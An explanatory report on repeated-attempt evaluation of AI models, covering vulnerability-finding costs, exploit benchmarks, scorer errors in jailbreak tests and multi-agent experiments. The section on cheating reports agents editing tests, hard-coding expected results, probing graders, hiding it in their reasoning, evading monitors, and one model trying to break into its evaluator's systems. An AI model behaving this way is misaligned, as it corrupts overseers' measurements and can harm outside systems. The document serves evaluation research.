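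A model that is cheap per attempt may not be cheap per success. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far on the corporate range than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older, and if it always stalls at the same step, more attempts at $1.19 each won't help. However, on the narrower exercises that DeepSeek and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus cost $12.50.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why agents are getting more expensive to run. Agents now take on longer tasks, which would also cost more if people did them, and they may also be using more compute relative to what a person would charge for the same task. Only the second would eventually make agents too expensive to use. If an expert charges $100 an hour, the 20-hour range attack would cost $2,000, so even an agent that succeeded in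 one of every ten $85 attempts would be cheaper, at an average of $850 per success.

AISI suggests choosing a budget by calculating the cost per success at several limits. This cost is lowest at an intermediate limit, because a very low limit allows hardly any successes, and with a very high one, most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong.

That point suits someone who wants results cheaply, but scores measured there can understate what a model can do. Suppose 10% of attempts succeed at a limit of 10 million tokens and cost $2 each on average, while 25% succeed at 50 million tokens and cost $8 each. A success costs $20 at the lower limit and $32 at the higher one, but an evaluator who stopped at the lower limit would miss three fifths of the successes. AISI's other proposal, to keep raising the budget until the model stops solving new tasks, is more suitable for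 a safety test.

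## Finding software vulnerabilities with many runs

Someone who searches a real program for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use to crash it, read its data or take control of it) doesn't know how many there are or whether any remain, whereas an evaluator who sets a hacking exercise knows that it has a solution. Repeated attempts suit this search because one valid finding can justify many failures, for an attacker or a defender. Software can also often check the findings, which lets a user pick the valid ones out of thousands of failed attempts. For example, AddressSanitizer checks running software for invalid uses of memory, and confirms a reported memory flaw if the model's test input triggers such a use.

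Other flaws are harder to check. Software may appear to run normally while someone exploits it, so the checker needs a specific rule for what counts as a violation (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, *The History Is the Detector*, 2026).

### A hundred attempts at one flaw

An early case comes from a security researcher's test of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, describes sending the model about 3,300 lines of code from the Linux kernel 100 times. The code contained a flaw that Heelan had already found by hand. The model found it in 8 attempts, reported no flaw in 66 and gave false reports in 28. (Heelan's published figures add up to 102.)

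At o3's success rate of 8% per attempt, ten attempts have a 57% chance of finding the flaw at least once, and 36 have a 95% chance. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it in 3 of 100 attempts, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 found it in none. Heelan describes o3 as two to three times better than Sonnet 3.7, but with counts this small, the difference could be due to chance.

Heelan then sent o3 a larger body of code, about 12,000 lines, another 100 times. The model found the original flaw only once. At that rate, a 95% chance of finding it takes about 300 attempts instead of 36. But the larger input also contained more flaws to find, and the other reports included a real one that Heelan hadn't known about, now catalogued as CVE-2025-37899.

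Heelan put the ratio of valid to invalid reports in the second test at about 1 to 50. In a reply to a reader, Heelan compared the method to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. If something can verify the results, it doesn't matter that 99% of them are nonsense. Without a checker, somebody has to read about 50 invalid reports for each valid one, and Heelan was not sure of being diligent enough to go through each of o3's reports carefully with so many false ones.

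### The price of the whole search

Anthropic used the same approach on a much larger scale with Claude Mythos Preview, which it initially released only to selected companies and open-source developers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness. Each agent gets a short prompt to find a vulnerability and works in an isolated environment that contains the program and its source code. It reads the code, runs experiments, and then either reports a vulnerability or states that it found none. To avoid hundreds of reports of the same flaw, the harness has each agent focus on a different file, starting with the files that the model considers most promising. Another agent then discards findings that are false or trivial.

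About 1,000 attempts to find vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that could let an attacker crash machines remotely. The attempt that found it cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known in advance which attempt would succeed.

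A buyer who wanted only that one flaw, without knowing where it was, would have had to budget for roughly the whole search, about 400 times the price of the attempt that found it. If every finding was valuable to the buyer, the total works out to roughly $500 per finding, taking "several dozen" to mean about 40. This expected cost per success averages over flaws of very different severity and excludes the cost of having people check the reports.

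The search also doesn't mean that each attempt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the 27-year-old flaw, because the agents focused on different files. An agent assigned to the right file might find the flaw nearly every time or hardly ever, and measuring that rate would require repeated attempts on that file.

A search of FFmpeg, a widely used video library, took several hundred attempts and cost roughly $10,000. Carlini and colleagues encountered no false positives in that search because AddressSanitizer confirmed each crash.

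### From a flaw to a working exploit

An exploit is code that uses a flaw to do something unauthorised, such as running an attacker's program. Tests of exploit development usually give the model a known flaw, so they measure a different ability from the searches above.

Anthropic's first such test of Mythos Preview used flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. There were 50 flaws, with five attempts at each, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. In May 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) added results from three more benchmarks. ExploitBench uses flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. ExploitGym covers V8, the Linux kernel and many open-source projects. SCONE-bench uses smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain.

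| Test | Targets | Attempts per target | Conditions | Mythos Preview's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 50 flaws | 5 | Known crash supplied; browser's main defences removed | 181 of 250 attempts succeeded |
| ExploitBench | 41 flaws | 3 in each of two versions | 300 turns; fix for the flaw supplied; V8's sandbox in place | Full control of the V8 process for 21 flaws |
| ExploitGym | 898 flaws | 1 | Two hours; description and triggering input supplied; defences off | 157 successes with the intended flaw |
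| SCONE-bench | 12 contracts | 8 | Local simulation; the model must find the flaw itself | All 12 exploited |

The last column mixes different measures. The Firefox figure of 72% is an average over single attempts. The 181 successes must cover at least 37 of the 50 flaws and could cover all of them, so pass@5 was between 74% and 100%. The SCONE-bench result counts the best of eight attempts, and a model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in eight.

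Mythos Preview's 17% success rate on ExploitGym is low partly because some of the benchmark's flaws probably can't be exploited in the required way. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the benchmark's creators estimate that 60% to 70% of the flaws can be, which would put the model's success rate on those at about 27%. The model reached the goal another 69 times through a flaw other than the intended one, which an attacker would count as a success but the benchmark doesn't.

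The improvement over earlier models was large under every set of conditions. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice on the Firefox test and 15 times on ExploitGym. On ExploitBench, no other model gained full control with the standard harness. But the Firefox and ExploitGym results don't show how often the exploits would work against the same software with its normal defences.

### How much would more attempts find?

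Two identical scans of the same code rarely report the same set of flaws. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) compares two scans by each of several models. Depending on the model, between 35% and 83% of the valid findings appeared in both scans. An average scan therefore found 68% to 91% of the two scans' combined valid findings. Wu and colleagues ran ten identical scans, each of which produced 125 to 147 findings. Together, the scans produced 243 different findings, only 56 of which appeared in every scan.

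This overlap can be used to estimate how many vulnerabilities remain undiscovered. Statisticians developed the methods for this partly to count species, whose total number is also unknown.

The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next detection is a flaw nobody has seen yet. If n is the number of detections so far, including repeats, and f1 is the number of flaws detected exactly once, then

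chance that the next detection is new ≈ f1 / n

If a randomly chosen detection had come last, it would not have been new unless it was the only detection of its flaw. This is true of f1 of the n detections, so the probability that the last detection is new is f1/n.

The Chao estimator gives a lower bound on the total number of flaws. Suppose there are N flaws and m scans, and each scan has the same chance p of finding any given flaw. The expected numbers of flaws found in exactly one scan and in exactly two are

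f1 = N × m × p × (1 − p)^(m − 1)

f2 = N × [m(m − 1)/2] × p^2 × (1 − p)^(m − 2)

Squaring the first and dividing by the second removes p from everything except a factor of (1 − p)^m. Rearranging gives N × (1 − p)^m, the number of flaws that every scan missed:

unseen flaws = [(m − 1)/m] × f1^2 / (2 × f2)

If some flaws are harder to find than others, the formula gives a lower bound on the number of unseen flaws. Intuitively, when scans find many flaws only once and few flaws twice, the total number of flaws is large.

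*AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the figures needed for both calculations. The security company Echo used the same harness to search three widely used open-source projects with Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The models produced 446 findings. After Echo removed duplicates, false positives and issues that no attacker could reach, 121 distinct potential issues remained. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

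The three models together found 121 issues, of which 100 were found by one model, 20 by two and 1 by all three. That is 100 + 40 + 3 = 143 detections, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next detection is a new issue is 100/143, or 70%. The Chao estimate of the number of issues not yet found is (2/3) × 100^2 / (2 × 20), or about 167. This gives an estimated total of about 288 issues, of which the models found 42%.

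The counts fit the simplest version of the model well. If each of 288 issues had a one-in-six chance of turning up in any given search, about 1.3 should have turned up in all three searches, and one did. This is weak evidence, because other explanations would fit three numbers equally well.

The formula assumes that the three searches are interchangeable, which contradicts Echo's main conclusion. If each model could find nearly all flaws of certain kinds but no others, and these kinds differed between models, there would be many single detections and few double ones. The formula would then give a high estimate of undiscovered flaws when almost none remained. If all three models miss the same kinds of flaw because they learned from similar code, the true total could be well above 288.

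Repeating each model's search would help to separate these cases. It would also show how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from chance, since two scans by the same model can differ considerably too. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects by testing ten inexpensive models on 95 known flaws, with four passes per model. The researchers work at AISLE, a company with its own AI vulnerability scanner. Four passes found 12 to 20 more flaws per model than one pass. Four passes by the best model found 65 flaws, while one pass by each of the four leading models found 68 on average, so mixing models helped only slightly more than repeating the best one. Mixing saved more money, however. Twelve passes split among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while the best model's four passes cost $128.

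SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* likewise reports that several models together found much more than any one of them. PentesterLab (2026) notes that variation between attempts, normally a nuisance, can be an advantage when looking for vulnerabilities.

False reports distort the estimates as well. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), models scanned the same small programs five times. Of the flaws they found that Snyk's own scanner had also listed, 85% appeared in all five scans, compared with 14% of their other reports. Half of those other reports appeared just once. Some may be real flaws that Snyk's scanner missed, but false reports probably tend to appear only once and so inflate f1. If 30 of Echo's 100 single detections were false, the estimated total would fall from 288 to 173. Duplicates also inflate the estimate. If ten of the 100 single detections were really five issues that two models had described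 differently, the total would be 224.

From their ten scans, Wu and colleagues calculated a Chao estimate of about 302 findings, which means the scans had produced about 80% of what further identical scans might report. They warned that the estimate is not the number of real flaws. Such estimates exclude flaws that the models have no chance of finding. In one version of the HoF-Bench test, 40 passes by ten models missed 11 of the 95 known flaws, nine of them in C programs.

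### Can small models do the same?

Shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISLE's founder, Fort, argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much of its analysis did not need such a powerful model. Fort gave eight small or cheap models the function that contained one of Anthropic's best-known findings, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, and all eight found it. Only one model fully explained a subtler flaw in OpenBSD. Fort acknowledged that the models had not searched whole codebases, but argued that a well-designed system could select the code for them to examine.

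A reader then pointed out that one of the models also reported a flaw in the corrected version of the FreeBSD code. Fort ran six models three times each on both versions. All six found the flaw in the original every time, but only one judged the corrected code correctly every time, and three wrongly reported a flaw in it every time. For those three, a perfect detection score is weak evidence that they can recognize the flaw, because a model that always answers "vulnerable" would get the same score.

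Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) objects that AISLE's prompts revealed too much. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models the whole file containing each flaw, with eight attempts per model. No attempt produced a fully correct finding for either flaw. The models did much better when given only the relevant function, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the FreeBSD flaw in all eight attempts.

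Eight misses are not strong evidence of inability, since a model that succeeds 31% of the time would miss eight times in a row in about one test in 20. Results also depend on the setup. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts. But The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that in a test by another company, Vidoc, Opus 4.6 found the flaw in all three attempts and GPT-5.4 found it in none.

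AISLE responded by removing the hints. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that has a cheap model read every file separately and then review its own findings in several rounds. GPT-5.4-nano, then OpenAI's cheapest model, found the FreeBSD flaw in two of three attempts on the file containing it. Fort also scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, and the OpenBSD kernel. Both scans and all the benchmark tests cost under $100 in total. This work uncovered several real bugs, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed.

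Scanning every file removes the need to know where to look, but it produces more false reports. If a scanner wrongly flags 1% of 35,000 files, it produces 350 false reports. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own review, and Fort examined only the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores. The published tests of the scanner did not include Anthropic's OpenBSD flaw, the harder of the two, so they don't show whether this method would find it.

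In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar repeated the FreeBSD test on about 50 files with two models that run on an ordinary graphics card. Both models seemed to miss the flaw at first, but those results were unlucky. On repetition, Gemma 4 31B detected it in 17 of 17 scans, and the finding survived GPT-OSS-20B's review in 11 of 14 tries. However, Gemma's original scan had reported 30 flaws, of which only one was real, and it was not the one being tested for. An extra step that checked whether an attacker could reach the code in question cut the 30 reports to five.

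Later comparisons have had mixed results. FreeBSD published eight security advisories in April 2026, and Fort's *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days* attributes three to AISLE and three to Anthropic. AISLE used its full system for these, so the tie is little evidence of what small models can do by themselves. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* covers one kind of web flaw, in which a program fails to check whether a user may see a particular record. Mythos found 13.9% of the flaws, and 80% of its reports were correct. GPT-5.6 Terra found 29.4%, with 83.3% of its reports correct, at $2.84 a scan.

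Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in developing exploits, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but that its advantage in finding flaws is uncertain. In May 2026, 21 organisations disclosed 262% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 average. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. On curl, a data-transfer program that other AI tools had already searched thoroughly, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and made four false reports.

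A fair test would give both kinds of model the same code and the same budget, including the cost of checking. Echo's comparison comes close. Mythos 5.1 had the most validated findings, but its search cost $303. GLM-5.3's search cost $22 and found some issues that Mythos missed. Fourteen searches with GLM would have cost about as much as one with Mythos. They might have found more issues, or mostly the same ones along with more false reports.

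### Who checks the findings?

By May 22, 2026, Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. Help Net Security reports that outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and judged 1,726, or 90.8%, to be real. Anthropic probably did not choose those 1,900 at random. If it sent the most convincing candidates first, the rate among the other 21,119 could be much lower. Reviewing the rest at one hour each would take one person more than ten years of full-time work.

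Reviewers also have to decide which flaws to fix first, and the models' severity ratings are an unreliable guide. Among 27 of the published flaws, Mythos Preview's rating differed from the final one in 14 cases and was too high in 13 of those. Only one of its eight "critical" ratings was kept. In one case the maintainers lowered "critical" to "low" because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Carlini and colleagues had reported much better agreement, with outside experts giving exactly the same rating in 89% of 198 cases. The gap may be partly due to the different samples, but maintainers also know how people install and use their software, which neither a model nor an outside expert can easily learn from the code.

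*Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (Axios, 2026) reports that companies that tried Mythos Preview and similar models found they worked best alongside experienced researchers who could separate exploitable flaws from noise. Even in HoF-Bench, where the scanner was given the files to examine, models produced between 3.4 and 4.1 distinct findings for each known flaw they rediscovered. Once reviewers fall behind, further attempts mainly add to the backlog of unreviewed findings. Anthropic has confirmed vulnerabilities that it has not yet sent to maintainers, because neither it nor its partners have enough people to process them.

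## False successes from scorer errors and cheating

A scorer's mistakes accumulate with attempts just as real failures do. If a scorer wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, then within 100 attempts it will flag at least one answer for 63% of requests. The evaluator would then report an ASR@100 of 63% for a model that never gave a harmful answer.

When the real behaviour is rare, nearly all of the scorer's flags can be false. Suppose a model does something harmful once in 10,000 attempts, and the scorer catches every case but also flags 1% of harmless answers. On average, 10,000 attempts produce one real failure and about 100 false alarms. Making more attempts doesn't improve this ratio, because both numbers grow at the same rate.

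An evaluator who knows the scorer's error rates can try to correct for them. If α is the true share of harmful answers, then

flagged share = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of harmful answers that the scorer flags and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of harmless ones. In the example, the flagged share is 1.01%, and solving for α gives the right answer, 0.01%. But if the evaluator believes that the FPR is 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected rate is eleven times too high. If the evaluator believes it is 1.1%, the corrected rate is negative. Measuring a 1% error rate to within about 0.01 percentage points takes roughly a million labelled answers, so the correction is of little use for behaviour much rarer than the scorer's mistakes.

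### One model, three scorers

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much scorers' results can differ. They sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model, and sampled 100 answers to each at temperature 0.8.

| Scorer | What counts as a success | One answer per request | 100 answers per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | No phrase from a list of refusals | 0% | 100% |
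| Fine-tuned classifier | A risk score above 0.5 | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with written criteria | No refusal, and a specific and convincing answer | 0% | 50% |
| Manual inspection | The inspector's own judgement | not reported | about 42% |

The three scorers agreed completely on single answers but disagreed on repeated attempts. Keyword matching did worst because it counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, and some of the 100 answers were incoherent text containing words from the request.

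If the manual figure is right, 29 of the 50 requests never produced a harmful answer, so the classifier must have wrongly flagged at least 19 of those 29, and Qwen3 at least four. If errors were independent, error rates of about 1.1% and 0.15% per answer would be enough to explain this, and both scorers would look excellent in an ordinary check on single answers. But the manual figure is an informal estimate that depends on one person's judgement.

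Scorer errors can also be systematic. One attack in the study translated requests into less widely spoken languages. Its success rate across three models was 96.0% when scored by keyword matching and 2.7% when scored by Qwen3. For one model, Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a much larger human check of 6,642 answers from four open models under five kinds of attack. An automatic scorer had flagged all of these answers as harmful, but human labellers judged only 1,437 of them, or 22%, to be harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) The count was this low even though the labellers treated an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, including when its instructions would not have worked.

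On average, four other scorers were only slightly more accurate than chance on this set. That understates their accuracy in normal use, because the set leaves out the clear refusals that make up most answers in a real test. But the flagged answers determine ASR. False alarms inflated the results of best-of-N attacks in particular, which made up to 10,000 attempts per request. Hughes and colleagues, who introduced that attack, had reviewed their flagged answers by hand, so the finding mainly affects people who rerun the attack with only an automatic scorer.

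The paper suggests multiplying ASR by the scorer's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. This correction is rough because ASR is measured per request and precision per answer. If precision is 22% and a request has ten flagged answers, the chance that at least one is really harmful is 92% when the scorer's errors are independent, so multiplying by 22% would lower ASR far too much.

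It also suggests counting a request only if the scorer flags several answers to it. With a false positive rate of 1% and 100 attempts, requiring three flags instead of one cuts the share of requests wrongly counted from 63% to 8%. But it also makes a request with a real 1% chance of a harmful answer just as hard to detect.

### Why resampling reaches a limit

False positives also limit people who use repeated attempts to get correct answers. A programmer might let a model write programs until one passes the tests. With enough attempts, pass@k approaches 100% for any task the model can solve at all, but the programmer gets the first program that passes, which may be wrong.

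Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, a paper first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*, showed that no amount of compute removes this problem. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p, and the checker accepts a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. An attempt is then both correct and accepted with probability a = t × p, and the checker accepts it, correct or not, with probability s = t × p + f × (1 − p). Earlier rejections don't affect later attempts, so the first accepted answer is correct with probability a/s, however long it took to appear. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the resulting formula for N attempts:

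chance of ending with a correct answer = (a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

For example, suppose p is 10%, f is 5%, and the checker accepts every correct answer. At least one correct answer appears in 65% of ten-attempt runs, but the user receives a correct one in only 55%. With 100 attempts, at least one answer is almost certainly correct, but the user's chance of receiving a correct one has leveled off at 69%.

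False acceptances lower the success rate only slightly when there are few attempts. Iyengar proves that the loss is at most N × f, where N is the number of attempts and f is the fraction of wrong answers the checker accepts. If a checker accepts one wrong answer in 1,000, the success rate over ten attempts falls by at most one percentage point.

To measure the limit, Stroebl and colleagues had models write programs for HumanEval and a similar benchmark, MBPP. They used each benchmark's original tests as the checker and a much more thorough set of tests to decide whether the accepted programs worked. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the thorough tests more often. For several of these models, even the accepted programs were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so those models could not match GPT-4o even with an infinite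 number of attempts.

False positives also became more common in later attempts, although each attempt was independent. As in the jailbreak tests, the easy cases drop out first, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones. The paper illustrates this with a simplified model based on Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy and the rest are hard. Attempts are correct 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones, and the tests accept a quarter of all wrong programs. As a result, 16% of the programs accepted on a first attempt are wrong, compared with 42% on a second and 58% on a third. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the third attempt does more harm than good. When the harm was four times as large as the good, the best number of attempts in the HumanEval experiment was five or fewer for all four models tested.

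These benchmarks consist of short, simple problems, and the effect came largely from tasks with poor tests. The effect disappears when the checker never accepts an incorrect solution, as with software that verifies mathematical proofs.

Later work has confirmed the limit in other settings. On a set of mathematics problems, Iyengar reports, samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct included a correct answer 98% of the time, but the most common answer was correct only about 43% of the time. Iyengar also found that tests accept a larger share of wrong programs when a stronger model wrote them. This finding and the earlier result can both be true, though they sound like opposites. Suppose a weak model is right 20% of the time and 10% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 80% of the time and 20% of its wrong programs pass. Wrong programs then make up 29% of the weak model's accepted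 work and only 5% of the strong model's.

### Agents that cheat

In the cases above, wrong answers pass by accident. An agent can also cheat, which means getting a success recorded through a shortcut the task was not meant to allow. Cheating in this sense doesn't require an intent to deceive.

Cheating distorts pass@k more than pass@1, because an agent that can't solve a task needs to cheat successfully only once in k attempts.

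AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, covers five models on hacking exercises in which the agent has to find a hidden string of characters. The rules of each exercise limit what it may do, and nobody prompted the models to cheat. An automated monitor, itself a language model, read the full record of each attempt. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

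| Model | Attempts in which it tried to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If a model were equally likely to try to cheat on every attempt, and its attempts were independent, Mythos Preview would have a 56% chance of trying to cheat at least once in ten attempts, and GPT-5.4 would have a 78% chance. The true figures are probably lower, because cheating is likely to be more common on some exercises than on others.

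The agents searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that were not part of the exercise, and probed the evaluation software in case it revealed the answer. In one exercise, which AISI had misconfigured so that nobody could solve it, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. It set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI concedes that it could have succeeded against less secure systems. (In a separate incident, OpenAI models tried to hack the AI company Hugging Face to obtain a benchmark's solution.)

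The table counts tries at cheating, whether or not they succeeded. The monitor may have missed some, so the rates are lower bounds. AISI also reviews attempts by hand before it publishes capability scores, and to its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those scores. But cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol significantly affected METR's evaluation of that model.

AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheats. It suggests that the details of training matter more.

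### Does cheating rise with the number of tries?

Whether an agent cheated is often a matter of judgement, so some researchers use tasks that it can't complete honestly. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in two sets of programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. They either altered one expected result or added a test that conflicted with an existing one. They told the agents to follow the instructions over the tests and to stop if the two disagreed, so any pass meant that the agent had broken the rules.

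On 349 tasks based on real software bugs, GPT-5 passed 76% of those with one altered result and 54% of those with conflicting tests. On shorter, self-contained problems with one altered result, it passed only 2.9%. The agents edited the tests, wrote code that detected a particular test and returned the expected result, or changed how the program compared values so that a check always passed.

The agents could submit several times and see which tests had failed. Averaged over all the models, allowing multiple submissions raised cheating on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38% and honest success on the original tasks from 80% to 83%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that agents may be more likely to cheat once honest solutions have failed.

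The agent remembers its earlier failures, so these submissions all belong to one attempt. The 5-point rise is therefore a change in the probability of cheating per attempt. Fresh attempts add to the total in the usual way.

The effect was larger in *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026), which used a longer series of demands. Its benchmark, AgentPressureBench, has 34 tasks in which an agent builds a machine-learning model and tries to improve its score on a public test. The agent's files contain the answers to that test, but a second, private test stays hidden. After each round, a simulated user reports the public score and demands a better one, for up to 30 rounds. Thirteen models each attempted every task three times, for 1,326 attempts in total.

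In 403 attempts (30%), the agent used the public answers to raise its score, mostly by copying them or training on them. This happened on every task and with 12 of the 13 models. In a smaller trial with two models, the public score reached 100% in all ten attempts, while accuracy on the hidden test stayed near 81%.

The researchers also varied the tone of the demands, using four models on three tasks. On average, agents first exploited the answers in round 20 with polite encouragement, round 4 with insistent demands, and round 12 with abusive messages, so exploitation doesn't simply start earlier as pressure increases. Each average is based on only 12 attempts.

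The default instructions told agents that the public file contained the answers but did not explicitly forbid using them, so some of what the paper calls exploitation may be agents misunderstanding what the user wanted. An explicit ban reduced exploitation from all 12 attempts to one, while a milder reminder that the answers were meant for evaluation reduced it only to nine.

Unlike AISI, Chen and colleagues found that better models exploited the test more, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds. AISI may have tested too narrow a range of models to show a trend. It tested only five, all near the frontier, while Chen and colleagues tested models ranging from Llama 3 to GPT-5.4.

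### Remedies and their costs

Hiding the tests reduced cheating on ImpossibleBench to almost zero, but it also lowered scores on the original tasks because agents could no longer use the tests to check their work. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored those scores and stopped agents from editing the tests, but not from cheating in other ways. As a compromise, evaluators can show the agent one set of tests and score it on another, as AgentPressureBench does. Someone has to write the second set, and it catches only the faults it tests for.

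Clearer instructions take little effort to add, but their effect varies. On the short problems with conflicting tests, the strictest wording cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, while another OpenAI model, o3, still cheated 33% of the time. On the software bugs, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Giving agents a way to stop and ask for human help lowered that rate further, to 9%, but also slightly reduced honest performance. The same option reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

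Repeated scoring removes random errors but can make systematic ones worse. Suppose a judging model accepts each correct answer with a probability of 90%. Of the wrong answers, 30% are convincing, and the model accepts each of these with a probability of 80% and always rejects the rest. A single judgement then accepts 90% of correct answers and 24% of wrong ones. With a majority vote over many judgements, these figures rise to 100% and 30%. Wrong acceptances have grown by a quarter and right ones by a ninth, so a larger share of the accepted answers is now wrong. Iyengar proves that extra votes lower the limit on what resampling can achieve whenever wrong acceptances grow by a larger factor than right ones, and finds that real judging models met this condition on one of two benchmarks. Using different judges does not fully solve the problem, since a third of the wrong answers on a mathematics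 benchmark were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

Human review of the flagged answers avoids many of these errors, but it takes longer when the behaviour is rarer. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 attempts and the scorer has a 1% false positive rate, a reviewer has to read about 100 flagged answers to find each real one, which takes a little over three hours at two minutes per answer. If the failure occurs once in a million attempts, it takes about 330 hours. Reviewers who only need to estimate the scorer's precision can read a random sample of the flagged answers instead. Finding harmful answers that the scorer missed requires checking unflagged answers too.

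To catch cheating, reviewers have to read the record of the agent's actions, because its final answer may look like an honest success. Asking the agent is unreliable, since models in AISI's study described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. The reasoning a model writes as it works is not enough either. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of cheating in 40%.

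Evaluators therefore often have a model search the records and people confirm what it finds. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe how CAISI searched its old evaluation logs this way and found several cases of agents obtaining solutions or gaming the scorer. Such searches can miss much of the cheating. On ImpossibleBench, monitoring models caught 86% to 89% of cheating on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the software bugs. In one case, the monitor accepted the agent's explanation that its change kept the program compatible with older versions, although the change contradicted the instructions.

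## Coordination failures in groups of agents

Some failures, such as overwriting another agent's changes or fixing prices with a competitor, appear only when several agents act at once, so a company could test each agent alone thousands of times and never see them. Some of these failures also require a shared resource. Agents overload a system when they compete for its limited capacity, and they deadlock when each holds something that another needs and none releases it. Other failures develop over time, as when agents with conflicting instructions spend hours undoing each other's work before one locks the others out.

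To measure coordination failures, evaluators treat each run of the whole group, usually called an episode, as one attempt. If 80 agents share a code base for 12 hours, the evaluator gets one result about the group's behavior, not 80 independent results.

### Searching for vulnerabilities together

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments of this kind. In one, 45 agents with the same prompt looked for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects and could post on a shared forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code.

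With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million, while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million. But the independent agents were told to stay within the core directories, and roughly half of the group's findings lay outside them. Within those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per finding. Because the group had both a forum and the freedom to search anywhere, the experiment can't show how much the forum contributed. A fairer test would let the independent agents choose where to look.

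Of the 21 vulnerabilities the independent agents found, the group also found 12. Adding the independent search to the group's would therefore have contributed only nine new vulnerabilities, although Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary.

### Building software together

When agents search for vulnerabilities, one agent's miss doesn't spoil the others' searches, but agents writing a program together depend on each other's work. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Agents proposed changes as pull requests, which had to be merged to become part of the shared code. As the groups grew, the share of pull requests that were merged fell, steeply for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these models opened 876 and 980 pull requests but closed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

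Newer models merged most of their changes, but Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely by avoiding shared work. A typical agent from either model wrote almost all of each file it worked on, so its changes had little to conflict with. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial work on shared files. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

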